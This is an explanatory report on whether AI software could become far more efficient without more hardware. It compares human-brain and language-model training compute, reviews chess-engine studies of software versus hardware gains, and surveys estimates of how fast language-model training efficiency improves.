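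Neanderthals, who may have had larger brains than ours, could provide better evidence. If their language and reasoning turned out to be much weaker than ours, differences in brain design would look more important. Geneticists could also find out whether the changes that separate us from chimpanzees mainly make the brain grow for longer or mainly alter its wiring. AI developers can run a cleaner experiment by training the same design at different sizes. Shulman sees their success with larger models as support for his view. It shows that scale can produce new abilities, but not that it did so in our ancestors.

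Shulman's explanation could support large gains without more chips, although it may seem to favour buying them. A sixfold increase in calculation is small compared with the hundredfold jumps in training compute between earlier GPT models. If a sixfold increase could turn an ape into a human, a laboratory might achieve something similar by making its training six times more efficient. Cannell's explanation supports this possibility least, because if most of the gain came from culture, neither a better algorithm nor a larger brain would repeat it.

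### How much calculation a lifetime takes

Researchers estimate how much calculation a computer would need to imitate the brain, because neurons don't do arithmetic in steps. One method starts from synapses, the junctions through which neurons send signals. A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each carries an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second in total. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate each signal's effect, imitating the brain would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

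The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used this and other methods in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10%.

At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a person's brain does the equivalent of 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. The synapse method gives a range of 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, so the usual figure could be a hundred times too high or too low. Cannell estimates that the same learning would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP on AI chips, which are less suited to the brain's sparse connections.

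| Learner | Calculation (FLOP) | Multiple of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Person to age 30, usual estimate | 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Person to age 30, range from synapse method | 10²² to 10²⁶ | 0.01 to 100 |
| Person to age 32, Cannell's estimate for AI chips | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | 1 to 100 |
| GPT-4, estimate by Epoch AI | 2×10²⁵ | 20 |
| Grok 4, estimate by Epoch AI | 5×10²⁶ | 500 |
| GPT-6, as projected in 2025 | 10²⁹ | 100,000 |

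FLOP counts also don't include memory, which can limit a computer as much as arithmetic does. Cannell estimates that the brain stores about 10 terabytes, while a high-end AI chip had about 100 gigabytes of memory when he wrote. By his figures, ten such chips could match the brain's arithmetic, but matching its storage would take about 100. The brain also reads and changes its stored information much faster than one chip does.

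### Two estimates of the learning gap

Training Grok 4, a language model from xAI, took about 500 times as much computation as a person's brain does by age 30. The brain's computation is uncertain, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 50,000.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought give a much larger estimate, that language models learn "very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than humans". They also start from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime, but they compare it with 10²⁹ FLOP, their projection for a future model, GPT-6. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) shows where such a projection comes from. OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-2, and another increase of that size would bring GPT-6 to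 about 10²⁹ FLOP.

The two estimates differ by a factor of 200 because one is based on a model that already existed and the other on a forecast. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but the 10²⁹ figure is a projection from before the release, not an estimate of the compute OpenAI used.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated how far software could improve in an explosion that began with GPT-6. Their estimate depends on GPT-6 being about as capable as a person. If a model trained with 5×10²⁶ FLOP could do everything a person can, developers would need only a 500-fold improvement to match the brain's efficiency. If no model reached that level even with 10²⁹ FLOP, they would need more than a 100,000-fold improvement. Neither ratio compares a person and a model of the same overall ability.

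### Steven Byrnes's case for a brain-like algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like the brain, thinks the gap comes from using the wrong kind of algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have yet to discover. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units. Byrnes thinks it runs one general learning algorithm that starts out almost blank. People have used it to invent farming, computers and rockets, although evolution prepared them for none of these.

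The instructions for building a brain also have to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, which is far too little to list the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses. Most of what adults know must therefore come from learning, and the brain's starting design must be quite compact.

Byrnes thinks that someone who found this algorithm could train a human-level system from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics chip. In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he treated the brain's computation as an upper bound on what such a system would need, and noted that a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus implied far higher requirements. In *Foom & Doom 1* he expects training to take less than a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute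 is about 2×10²² FLOP, near the bottom of the range for a human lifetime. A chip that does 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would take about six years to do that much computation, and 1,000 such chips would take a little over two days if they worked together perfectly.

He also expects very quick progress after the discovery. He guesses that once the new kind of AI did anything impressive, researchers might need only 0 to 30 person-years to make it superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at almost everything. He says that crossing the same gap takes millions of person-years of research in the scenario *AI 2027*. If Byrnes is right, AI could become vastly more capable on existing chips without recursive self-improvement, because one discovery would provide most of the gain.

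His argument depends heavily on his belief that language models will never become superintelligent, however much developers improve them. He states this belief without defending it and accepts that he could be wrong. If language models can become superintelligent, the brain may still be evidence that a method needing less computing power exists, but developers wouldn't have to find that method first.

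### What the comparison leaves out

The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP covers one lifetime but not the evolution that came before it. Natural selection shaped the brain's layout, instincts and ways of learning over hundreds of millions of years, and each child inherits the results. A developer starts a language model with random weights, but also uses methods that other people spent years developing. A human life resembles the final training run, and evolution resembles the experiments before it. The estimate for Grok 4 also covers only its training, so it is reasonable to compare the two. But the comparison does not show how much computing power a laboratory would need for experiments to find a method as good as the brain's.

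A short answer can take a very long time to find. A 20-digit code fits on a slip of paper, but trying every possible code at a million a second would take about three million years. Researchers can do better than guess because they can study living brains, use mathematics and plan ahead, none of which evolution could do. As Shulman points out, they also don't have to begin by evolving cells. We therefore can't infer how long their search will take from how long evolution's took.

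People and language models also learn different things. A person learns to see, walk, handle objects and understand other people, along with one or two languages and perhaps one profession. A language model learns something about nearly every profession, in dozens of languages. Much of its extra training may go towards this wider knowledge, so a fair comparison would have to include it.

People differ most from language models in how little text they need. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words every day for 30 years would take in about 330 million words, while developers train large models on trillions. But the brain does far more calculation per word. Its 10²⁴ FLOP divided by 330 million words is about 3×10¹⁵ FLOP per word. A developer who used 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train a model on 20 trillion tokens would use only 2.5×10¹³ per token, less than a hundredth as much. The comparison is rough because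 the brain also uses much of its calculation for sight and movement, but it shows that a training method could need far fewer words without reducing compute by nearly as much.

Even if the brain's method would be much better for AI, we don't know how hard it is to find. One objection to Byrnes is that with so much money at stake, someone would already have found it. He admits that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare but gives examples of simple ideas that arrived late, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Mathematicians have also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a $1 million prize, but the proof could still turn out to be short.

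These examples show that a simple idea can go undiscovered, but they don't show that this one will be easy to find or develop. Byrnes says that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, and that none has led to a computer program with the cortex's abilities. That supports his claim that something important is missing, but decades of failure suggest that it is hard to discover. He expects human-level AI of this kind to take perhaps 5 to 25 more years.

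Other researchers think that machine learning has already discovered much of what makes the cortex work. A reader's comment on *Foom & Doom 1* attributes this view to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Cannell similarly thinks that evolution and AI researchers have arrived at the same general solution, learning with large neural networks. If so, people may learn more efficiently than AI because of many smaller advantages, and there may be no single discovery that would give AI all of them.

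### How far software could improve

The brain shows that its level of efficiency is possible, but computers might do better. Forethought starts with the factor of 100,000 between a human lifetime and the projected GPT-6. It multiplies this by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's estimate that software could become another 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times more efficient than human learning, which gives a range of 10⁹ to 10¹⁵. Forethought uses the middle of that range, 10¹², as its figure for the software loop's room for growth. It calls this a rough research note and says progress could slow long before reaching a physical limit.

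One reason to think AI could learn more than the brain from the same amount of computation is that people get very little training for the size of their brains. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers make the best use of additional compute by increasing a model's size and its training data at about the same rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that by this rule a human brain should learn from about 10,000 times as much data as a lifetime provides, which would take 300,000 years. Shulman's estimate is "many millions of years", so the figure is very uncertain. If the rule applies to brains, a smaller brain that studied for much longer could learn as much with less total computation.

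Biology also limits which methods a brain can use. A computer can apply the same learned weights in many places at once, while each synapse works only where it is. Neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, so by Yudkowsky's account a brain can complete only about 100 steps in a row each second, while a computer can complete billions. He thinks a good designer could use these long chains of steps to get the same intelligence from less computation. Cannell replies that modern chips are efficient only when they do a huge number of operations at once. Running one long chain would waste most of their computing power, which is why AI systems also work mostly in parallel.

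The estimate of 10¹² also depends on the starting point. If Grok 4 were as capable as a person, it would be about 500 times less efficient than human learning, not 100,000 times. Multiplying 500 by the same 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ would give a range of roughly 5×10⁶ to 5×10¹², with a middle value of 5×10⁹. That middle value is less than 1% of the original estimate, but it still leaves enormous room for improvement.

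Progress could also stop anywhere below an upper limit. A 100,000-fold gain takes about 17 doublings. For illustration, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating every stopping point along the way as equally likely. The average would then be a little over eight doublings, or about a 300-fold gain. Their projections for the next ten years range from a 1,000-fold gain in training efficiency without a software feedback loop to a billionfold gain with one.

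Cannell expects much less. He compares AI to video games, where each new generation of hardware allowed better graphics, and programmers such as John Carmack needed only a few years to find out what it could do. No programmer could run a modern game engine on a 1970s Atari console. Cannell has found ways that might make AI a few orders of magnitude more efficient, but he thinks developers will need most of that just to reach powerful general AI. One reader who shared some of his views expected software to improve by a factor of 10 to 1,000 before further progress required new hardware.

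The video-game example shows that fixed hardware has a limit, but not how close AI is to it. Cannell's more detailed argument, in his essay *Brain Efficiency*, is about how close the brain's hardware comes to physical limits on computing, and it doesn't directly address how efficient the brain's software is. For software, he relies mainly on the fact that evolution and AI researchers both arrived at neural networks. But neural networks can differ greatly in efficiency, and developers still find ways to train language models with less compute every year.

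Another reader objected that Cannell's reasoning would also have ruled out the rise of humans. The chimpanzee's brain also came from a very long search by evolution, yet a fairly similar brain gave humans far greater abilities. Cannell answers that language and culture made the difference, and that they can do so only once. If better brain design explains much of the difference, as Yudkowsky believes, then evolution had not come close to the limit with the chimpanzee, and we have less reason to think that it has with us.

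## Chess programs old and new on the same computer

Unlike human minds, an old chess program and a new one can run on the same hardware. Testers can give both programs equal time to choose their moves and count the wins. They can also slow the computer until the new program plays only as well as the old one did at full speed. These tests measure how much better a program can get with the same inference compute.

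### Elo ratings

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, devised by the Hungarian-American physicist Arpad Elo. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected share of the points, with a draw counting as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64%, rising to 76% with a 200-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997, was rated about 2850.

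A rating also measures strength only relative to the group of players in which it was earned. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) points out that lists for chess programs, ratings of human players and private test matches all use the same units, but 1800 in one is not the same strength as 1800 in another.

### How a chess program works

A chess program combines search with evaluation. It tries each of its legal moves, then each of the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those, down to some depth. It scores the position at the end of each line on factors such as the remaining pieces and the safety of the kings. Then it works backwards, assuming each side will choose its best move, and plays the move with the best guaranteed score.

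Pruning saves most of this work. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game even. It tries a second move and sees that the opponent has a reply that would win the program's queen. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies, because they can't make that move any better. In the programmers' forum thread *Hardware vs Software*, one contributor estimated that each extra level of search multiplies the number of positions by 40 without pruning and by 6 with it. A program with time for 60 million positions would therefore search just under five levels deep without pruning and ten with it.

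Better evaluation helps too. Stockfish, a free program that has been among the strongest for over a decade, long evaluated positions with a formula that experts had written and tuned by hand. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network they had trained on millions of positions that a search had already evaluated, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*. The network runs quickly on an ordinary processor because only part of it needs recalculating after a typical move. Stockfish gained more than 80 points in the developers' first tests. By the time they removed the old formula in 2023, it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*.

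### Four decades of mixed progress

Computers and programs improved together, so it is hard to tell from the historical record which mattered more. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected ratings from several lists and found that chess programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades. She estimated that hardware accounted for roughly half of the gain, but called the evidence very noisy. In 2008, for example, ratings on a Swedish list rose by an average of 120 points when it moved to computers with double the processor speed and four times as many cores. A much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time, so the jump at the top of the list reflected both faster hardware and a better program.

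Grace also found a cleaner comparison, between two versions of the program Rybka on equal hardware. Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, was rated 2892. The later Rybka 4.1 was rated 3102, a gain of 210 points that came from software alone.

Other research attributes more of the improvement to computing power. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) covers programs from 1957 to 2019, during which the computing power they used grew by a factor of 10⁸. Each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 242 points, and computing power explained 88% of the variation. But the programs that used more computing power were usually also newer, so better software probably accounts for some of the 242-point gain.

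### New programs on slow computers

An experimenter can separate the effects of software and compute by holding the program fixed and varying the compute. Grace reports that Ken Thompson did this in the 1970s with his chess machine Belle. He played versions that searched to different depths against each other. Each extra level of depth added about 200 rating points until the machine reached a rating of about 2000, after which the gains shrank.

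In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke estimated how well a modern chess program would have played on old computers. He played Stockfish 8 against slower versions of itself, and against older programs to calibrate the ratings. He concluded that Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov on a home computer from 1994. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, used 30 linked processors and 480 special chess chips. Hippke estimated that the gain from modern algorithms was equivalent to a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute.

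Hippke had estimated the speed of old machines from general processor ratings. A year later, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) instead used records of how many positions Stockfish could search on them. This moved his estimate of when Stockfish could have matched Kasparov on a home computer to 1997. The chess programs people actually ran on home computers reached Kasparov's level only around 2006, so Stockfish was still about ten years ahead of them.

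The second test also shows how much each halving of compute costs. These are some of the steps:

| Positions searched per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 | Points lost in the latest halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | – |
| 8.7 million | 3288 | 14 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 35 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 67 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

Extra compute clearly helps a slow program a lot and a fast one only a little. The losses don't rise perfectly smoothly, because Hippke played only 100 to 1,000 games at each step.

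### Turning rating points into compute

Hippke also tried the reverse, an old program on a new computer. Rebel 6.0, a leading program of the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish, so the gap was too large to measure. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) therefore compares a closer pair, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. CCRL, an independent rating list, rated the newer version 379 points higher.

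Good home processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish over those eight years. With eight times the compute, Stockfish 3 made up 189 points of the 379-point gap. Eight times the compute is three doublings, so each doubling added an average of 189 / 3 = 63 points. At that rate, Stockfish 3 would need 379 / 63 ≈ 6 doublings, or 2⁶ = 64 times the compute, to close the whole gap. By this conversion, eight years of better software were worth about 64 times as much compute.

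Hippke also measured the factor directly, by giving Stockfish 3 more time until it played as well as the newer version. It needed 32 times as much compute, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. This direct measurement is better evidence than the conversion, which combines a gap from one set of games with a rate from another. A factor of 32 in eight years means that software efficiency doubled about every 19 months.

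The conversion is also very sensitive to the assumed value of a doubling. *The new chess world champion* (2014) reports that the estimate had fallen from 50 points to nearer 30 within ten years. Applied to the same 379 points, the published rates give very different answers:

| Points per doubling | Where the rate comes from | Compute factor for 379 points |
|---|---|---|
| 73 | Programs from 1957 to 2019 | 37 |
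| 63 | Stockfish 3 in Hippke's test | 64 |
| 60 | Rule of thumb reported by Grace | 80 |
| 50 | Common estimate around 2004 | 190 |
| 30 | Estimate from 2014 | 6,400 |

The rating gap can also be misleading. In the Stockfish team's own matches between versions, the gap between Stockfish 3 and 13 was 631 points. At 63 points per doubling of computing power, that would equal about 1,000 times more computing power. Hippke concluded that such self-testing inflates the scores. A 600-game Chess.com tournament also suggests this. Stockfish with the new neural network, Stockfish 11 and a third program finished almost level, according to *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*.

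Hippke played only fast games, of 30 seconds or less, and expected longer ones to give similar results. In a separate comparison, *Some fun with Komodo 8*, a forum user found a gain of the same order. Shredder 6, from 2002, needed about 80 times as long as Komodo 8, from 2014, to play equally well. Most of the difference came from pruning. To search ten levels deep, Shredder examined an average of 2.3 million positions, compared with 64,000 for Komodo. Komodo also processed positions about twice as fast.

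### Why the answer depends on the hardware

The improvement in chess software can't be expressed as a single multiple of compute, because the multiple depends on the speed of the computer and the length of the game. In Hippke's test, one doubling of compute at the slow end gained Stockfish 8 335 points, while the last 97 points took 16 times as much compute. A 100-point improvement in software is therefore equivalent to a much larger increase in compute on a fast machine than on a slow one. Extra speed also adds less in longer games. According to Stockfish test data copied in *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), a 1% increase in speed adds 2.10 points in very short games but 1.43 in games six times as long.

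Programmers also write for the computers they have. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguished software that is simply better from software that is better suited to bigger machines, and proposed two matches. In the first, the old program runs on its original hardware, and the experimenter finds how little compute the new program needs to equal it. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds how much compute the old program needs to equal it. As an illustration, Christiano supposed that the new program might need 100 times less compute in the first match, and the old program 10,000 times more in the second. The larger factor would include the benefit of adapting to bigger computers.

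Some new methods do worse than older ones on old machines. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a large neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a 1990s processor. A bigger network might not run on such a machine.

The match on old hardware is the better guide for a laboratory that can't buy more chips. The laboratory's researchers can make their software more efficient, but they can't benefit from adapting it to computers they will never have. Hippke's factor of 32 comes from the match on new hardware, so it may be too high for such a laboratory.

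### Felten's argument against an explosion

The computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to challenge Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. In a January 2018 post for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, he observed that the ratings of the best programs had risen in almost a straight line for over 30 years, while computers and algorithms had both improved exponentially. Programmers had needed exponentially growing resources to keep improving the programs at a steady rate.

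Felten asked what would happen if designing better machines worked the same way. Let I be a machine's intelligence, and let the rate at which it improves itself depend on the logarithm of I:

dI/dt = k log I

The left-hand side is the speed at which intelligence grows, and k is a constant. If the right-hand side were kI, that speed would rise in proportion to intelligence, and growth would be exponential. With the logarithm, a machine a thousand times more intelligent improves itself only a little faster. Over a long time T, intelligence grows roughly as T log T. It increases 15-fold between T = 100 and T = 1,000. Linear growth would give a tenfold increase over the same period, and doubling every 100 steps would give a 512-fold increase.

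Felten found it very plausible that machine design is like this, though he didn't claim to know. He based this on his knowledge of complexity theory, the study of how much more a computer can achieve with more resources. He concluded that people who predict an explosion must explain why machine design would be different. The philosopher David Thorstad later reached a similar view in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), which argues that the case for an explosion depends on growth assumptions that its defenders have not supported well enough.

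Some readers objected that a steady rise in Elo is really exponential progress. Each 400-point Elo gain multiplies the expected ratio of game points won to lost by ten, so a scale based on that ratio would count each gain as a tenfold improvement. In his Princeton CITP reply, Felten accepted that both scales predict results equally well but called Elo the more natural measure of intelligence at chess. The US Chess Federation, for example, divides players into classes 200 Elo points wide.

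This reply creates a problem for his equation. If Elo measures intelligence, then intelligence already grows with the logarithm of resources, and the equation takes the logarithm a second time. Grace had suggested a better way to test whether self-improvement would accelerate, by measuring the results in the same units as the inputs. For AI, those units could be effective compute.

Suppose that an AI researcher's skill rises by one point with each doubling of effective compute, and that a laboratory has reached ten doublings, or 1,024 units. Under a version of Felten's equation, researchers with a skill of 10 add ten units a year, or about 1%. After 20 doublings, they have about a million units and add only 20 a year, so growth has almost stopped. If instead a skill of 10 doubles effective compute once a year and a skill of 20 doubles it twice a year, progress accelerates, even though skill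 still depends only on the logarithm of compute.

The efficiency of chess software has grown by multiples rather than by fixed amounts. If Stockfish's developers had added the same amount of efficiency each year, going from 16 to 32 times the original efficiency would have taken 16 times as long as the first doubling. The record doesn't show whether more skilful developers would have doubled efficiency faster, and the argument for accelerating progress depends on this. It also doesn't show how quickly new ideas become harder to find, which is the central issue for an automated laboratory.

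### Does AI research resemble chess?

One reason chess has diminishing returns is that each extra level of search multiplies the work. If each level takes six times as much work, looking two levels further ahead takes 36 times as much. Some research may also involve searching through a rapidly growing number of possibilities, but a researcher can sometimes find a better way to set up the problem, as Feynman did with his diagrams.

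Chess also has a ceiling, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten cited work by the computer scientist Ken Regan that put perfect play at a rating of about 3600, and expected progress to level off within a few years. Stockfish 14 had a rating of 3745 on CCRL's list for fast games in 2021, but that list uses a different scale, so the rating doesn't refute the estimate. Near the ceiling, even a much better program can't win many more games. This may partly explain why doubling a fast Stockfish's compute adds so few points. We have no comparable reason to think AI research is almost perfect.

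One reader of Christiano's proposal thought chess was unrepresentative. The reader argued that chess has a long, smooth record because no single discovery solved it, while in some other fields one paper has cut the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude. Another reader argued that the experiment would reveal little about AI unless it dealt with neural networks, which the strongest chess programs now use. Christiano replied that if doubling research effort brought similar returns in several fields, that would be some evidence of similar returns for neural networks.

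Grace's findings in other fields give this some support. In chess, Go, physics simulation and the other tasks she studied, better algorithms generally contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. The rate of improvement varied widely. Programs for one kind of planning problem roughly doubled in speed every year on the same hardware, while programs for a type of logic puzzle improved by only 5% to 15% a year. She warned that people tend to report on algorithms that have improved unusually fast.

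### People and computers behind the programs

Chess programs did not write their successors, so their history can't show whether self-improvement would accelerate. Stockfish plays far better than any human but can't program. It mainly helped improve later versions by supplying evaluated positions for training and opponents for testing. In the 2026 study of programming languages, AI coding agents wrote chess programs, but a stronger chess program wouldn't make those agents better programmers.

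The developers' computing power wasn't fixed either. Stockfish's programmers use a system called Fishtest, in which volunteers' computers play new versions against old ones. A change enters the program only if it passes a statistical test. Most changes have a tiny effect. An improvement of one rating point raises the expected score from 50% to 50.14%, and distinguishing that from luck with reasonable confidence takes about 240,000 games if half of them are draws.

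*Stockfish (chess)* reports that by June 2026, Fishtest had used more than 20,200 years of processor time to play over 10 billion games. A home computer with 16 cores would need more than 1,200 years to do the same work. Hippke's test, which found a 32-fold gain, therefore holds fixed only the compute used to play chess. It doesn't count the compute used to run the experiments or train the neural network.

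Programs can also use calculations done in advance, such as tables of perfect play for positions with few pieces. These tables are a much smaller problem for the comparison, because Hippke left them out and they add only 2.7 points to Stockfish 15, according to Stockfish test data in *Useful data*.

Because compute for experiments has grown, it is hard to tell how much progress came from the programmers' ideas. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) use Stockfish as a case study in *Estimating Idea Production* and warn that an estimate based only on the number of researchers can miss the contribution of this compute. It is also unclear whether to count only the people working on leading chess programs or everyone working on game-playing programs. When a field is new, the smaller group can grow much faster than the larger one, so the choice can change how productive the research appears.

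## Language-model training: how much compute the same result needs

The chess tests compared programs by the compute they used to play, but researchers mostly compare language models by the compute used to train them. They choose a level of performance, work out how much compute developers needed to reach it in different years, and see how fast that amount has fallen.

A new method's compute-equivalent gain is how many times more compute the old method would need to match it. A method that needs a quarter of the compute has a gain of four. Hernandez and Brown measured such a gain for image recognition in 2020, as recounted in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 15 months.

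Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend heavily on how fast language-model training becomes more efficient. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Yet published estimates of that rate for language models differ by a factor of ten.

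### Loss and benchmark scores

In pretraining, the main training run on a huge body of text, the usual measure of performance is the loss. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 5.3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 0.5%, and a loss of 4.4 means about 1.2%. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss never reaches zero. Gundlach and colleagues put the lowest possible loss for the web pages they used at 1.9, a typical probability of 15%.

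Loss falls smoothly as models improve, so researchers can use it to compare even very small ones. But it depends on the text and on how a program splits it into tokens, which makes it a poor way to compare models that learned from different data. Benchmark scores, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly, are closer to what users care about. However, developers can prepare a model for the questions, and once every model gets nearly everything right, the scores no longer show which is better.

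### Three times a year, or twenty

In February 2026 Epoch AI published Anson Ho's review of the main estimates of how fast language-model training has become more efficient. Ho was the lead author of two of those estimates. In 2024 he and his co-authors studied hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023, using a statistical model that related each one's performance to its size, training data and release date. Later models performed better than their size and data could explain, and the researchers attributed the difference to algorithmic progress. They estimated that the compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of about three each year.

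Three studies from 2025 rely more on tests of what models can do. Ho and a different group of co-authors estimated with their main method that the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of six each year, and they got higher figures with two other methods. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated a factor of three. Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, found a median factor of 16 and settled on 20 after weighing other evidence.

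| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same result | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and co-authors, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and co-authors, 2025, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and co-authors, 2025, direct observation | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| Ho and co-authors, 2025, simpler regression | 20 times | 7 to 40 |
| Scher, 2025, overall judgement | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

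The ranges are so wide partly because companies rarely publish their training compute, which leaves few models to compare. Scher chose a level of ability, plotted the models that had reached it by date and training compute, and drew a line through them. With only a handful of points, the slope of the line can be badly wrong. Epoch AI's review gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI released Grok 4. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training compute. A line drawn through those two models alone would imply a fivefold gain every month, which is 5¹², or about 240 million times, a year.

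Statistical models produce fewer absurd results but need stronger assumptions. Ho's 2024 model assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. But a laboratory with more chips may also have better methods, and the model can't separate the effects of the two. Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as little as one-ninth of the estimate. Ho calls the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

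A simpler comparison still suggests that the compute needed for the same result falls several-fold each year. OpenAI used about as much compute to train gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, as it had used for GPT-3 in 2020, but the newer model scores far higher on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Judging by how scores rose with compute in other GPT models, this is a two- to fivefold gain in efficiency per year. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI review is about tenfold per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. His guess includes progress made after pretraining, which the other estimates capture poorly.

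Running a model with a given level of ability also takes less compute than it used to. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* relies mainly on an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. The estimate is based on the prices of openly available models and adjusted for improvements in hardware. For a laboratory that uses its chips to run AI researchers, this rate matters more than the training rate.

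### Catching up with the best model

A developer who matches last year's best model with a tenth of the compute has made catch-up progress. Frontier progress means building a better model than anyone has built before. A self-improving laboratory needs frontier progress, but a line drawn through models that reached the same level measures how little compute developers need to repeat an old result.

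Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, is one way to catch up with less compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 40% fewer weights, and took 3% as much compute to train. By the usual accounting, this is a gain of more than 30 times. But developers had to train BERT first, and DistilBERT was slightly worse. Epoch AI points out in its review that if the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce its result with less compute, but it doesn't help a developer surpass that result with another 10²⁵ FLOP.

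Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text written by an existing model. Researchers who estimate algorithmic progress normally leave out the compute used to train that existing model. This makes sense for a company that learns from a competitor's model, because the competitor supplied that compute. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has to use some of them to train the first model itself, although it can then use that model's text to train many others. High estimates of catch-up progress, such as Scher's, therefore probably exaggerate how fast a leading laboratory could advance alone. However, distillation, which means training one model on another's output, can't fully explain these estimates, because some researchers tried to leave out distilled models and still found very fast progress.

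### Better data

Even the estimates for the frontier are hard to reconcile with what developers have changed. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model almost six years after OpenAI released GPT-2. If training had become ten times more efficient each year, it would have become about a million times more efficient over that period, yet the two designs have a lot in common.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that models need less compute for the same result mainly because their training data has improved. Developers once trained models on almost any text they could collect from the web, but now they filter it heavily and add material written for the tasks they want a model to do. Millidge says that Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has practically the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, and he attributes this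 almost entirely to its data. In his view, Qwen3's training prepared it for the tests far more than Llama 2's did. If he is right, some of the improvement is narrower than benchmark scores suggest. Llama 2 is probably better at questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which benchmarks don't test.

Millidge suggested training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, using one published model-building recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient since 2019, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

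Multiplying the two gains gives a total of about 44 times. But Patel and Han's direct comparison of the 2019 recipe and data with those of 2025 found a gain of 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over the six years, so the separate gains evidently can't just be multiplied. The combined rate is also well below Ho's threefold estimate. Patel and Han give several possible reasons, including the small size of their models and their choice of benchmarks.

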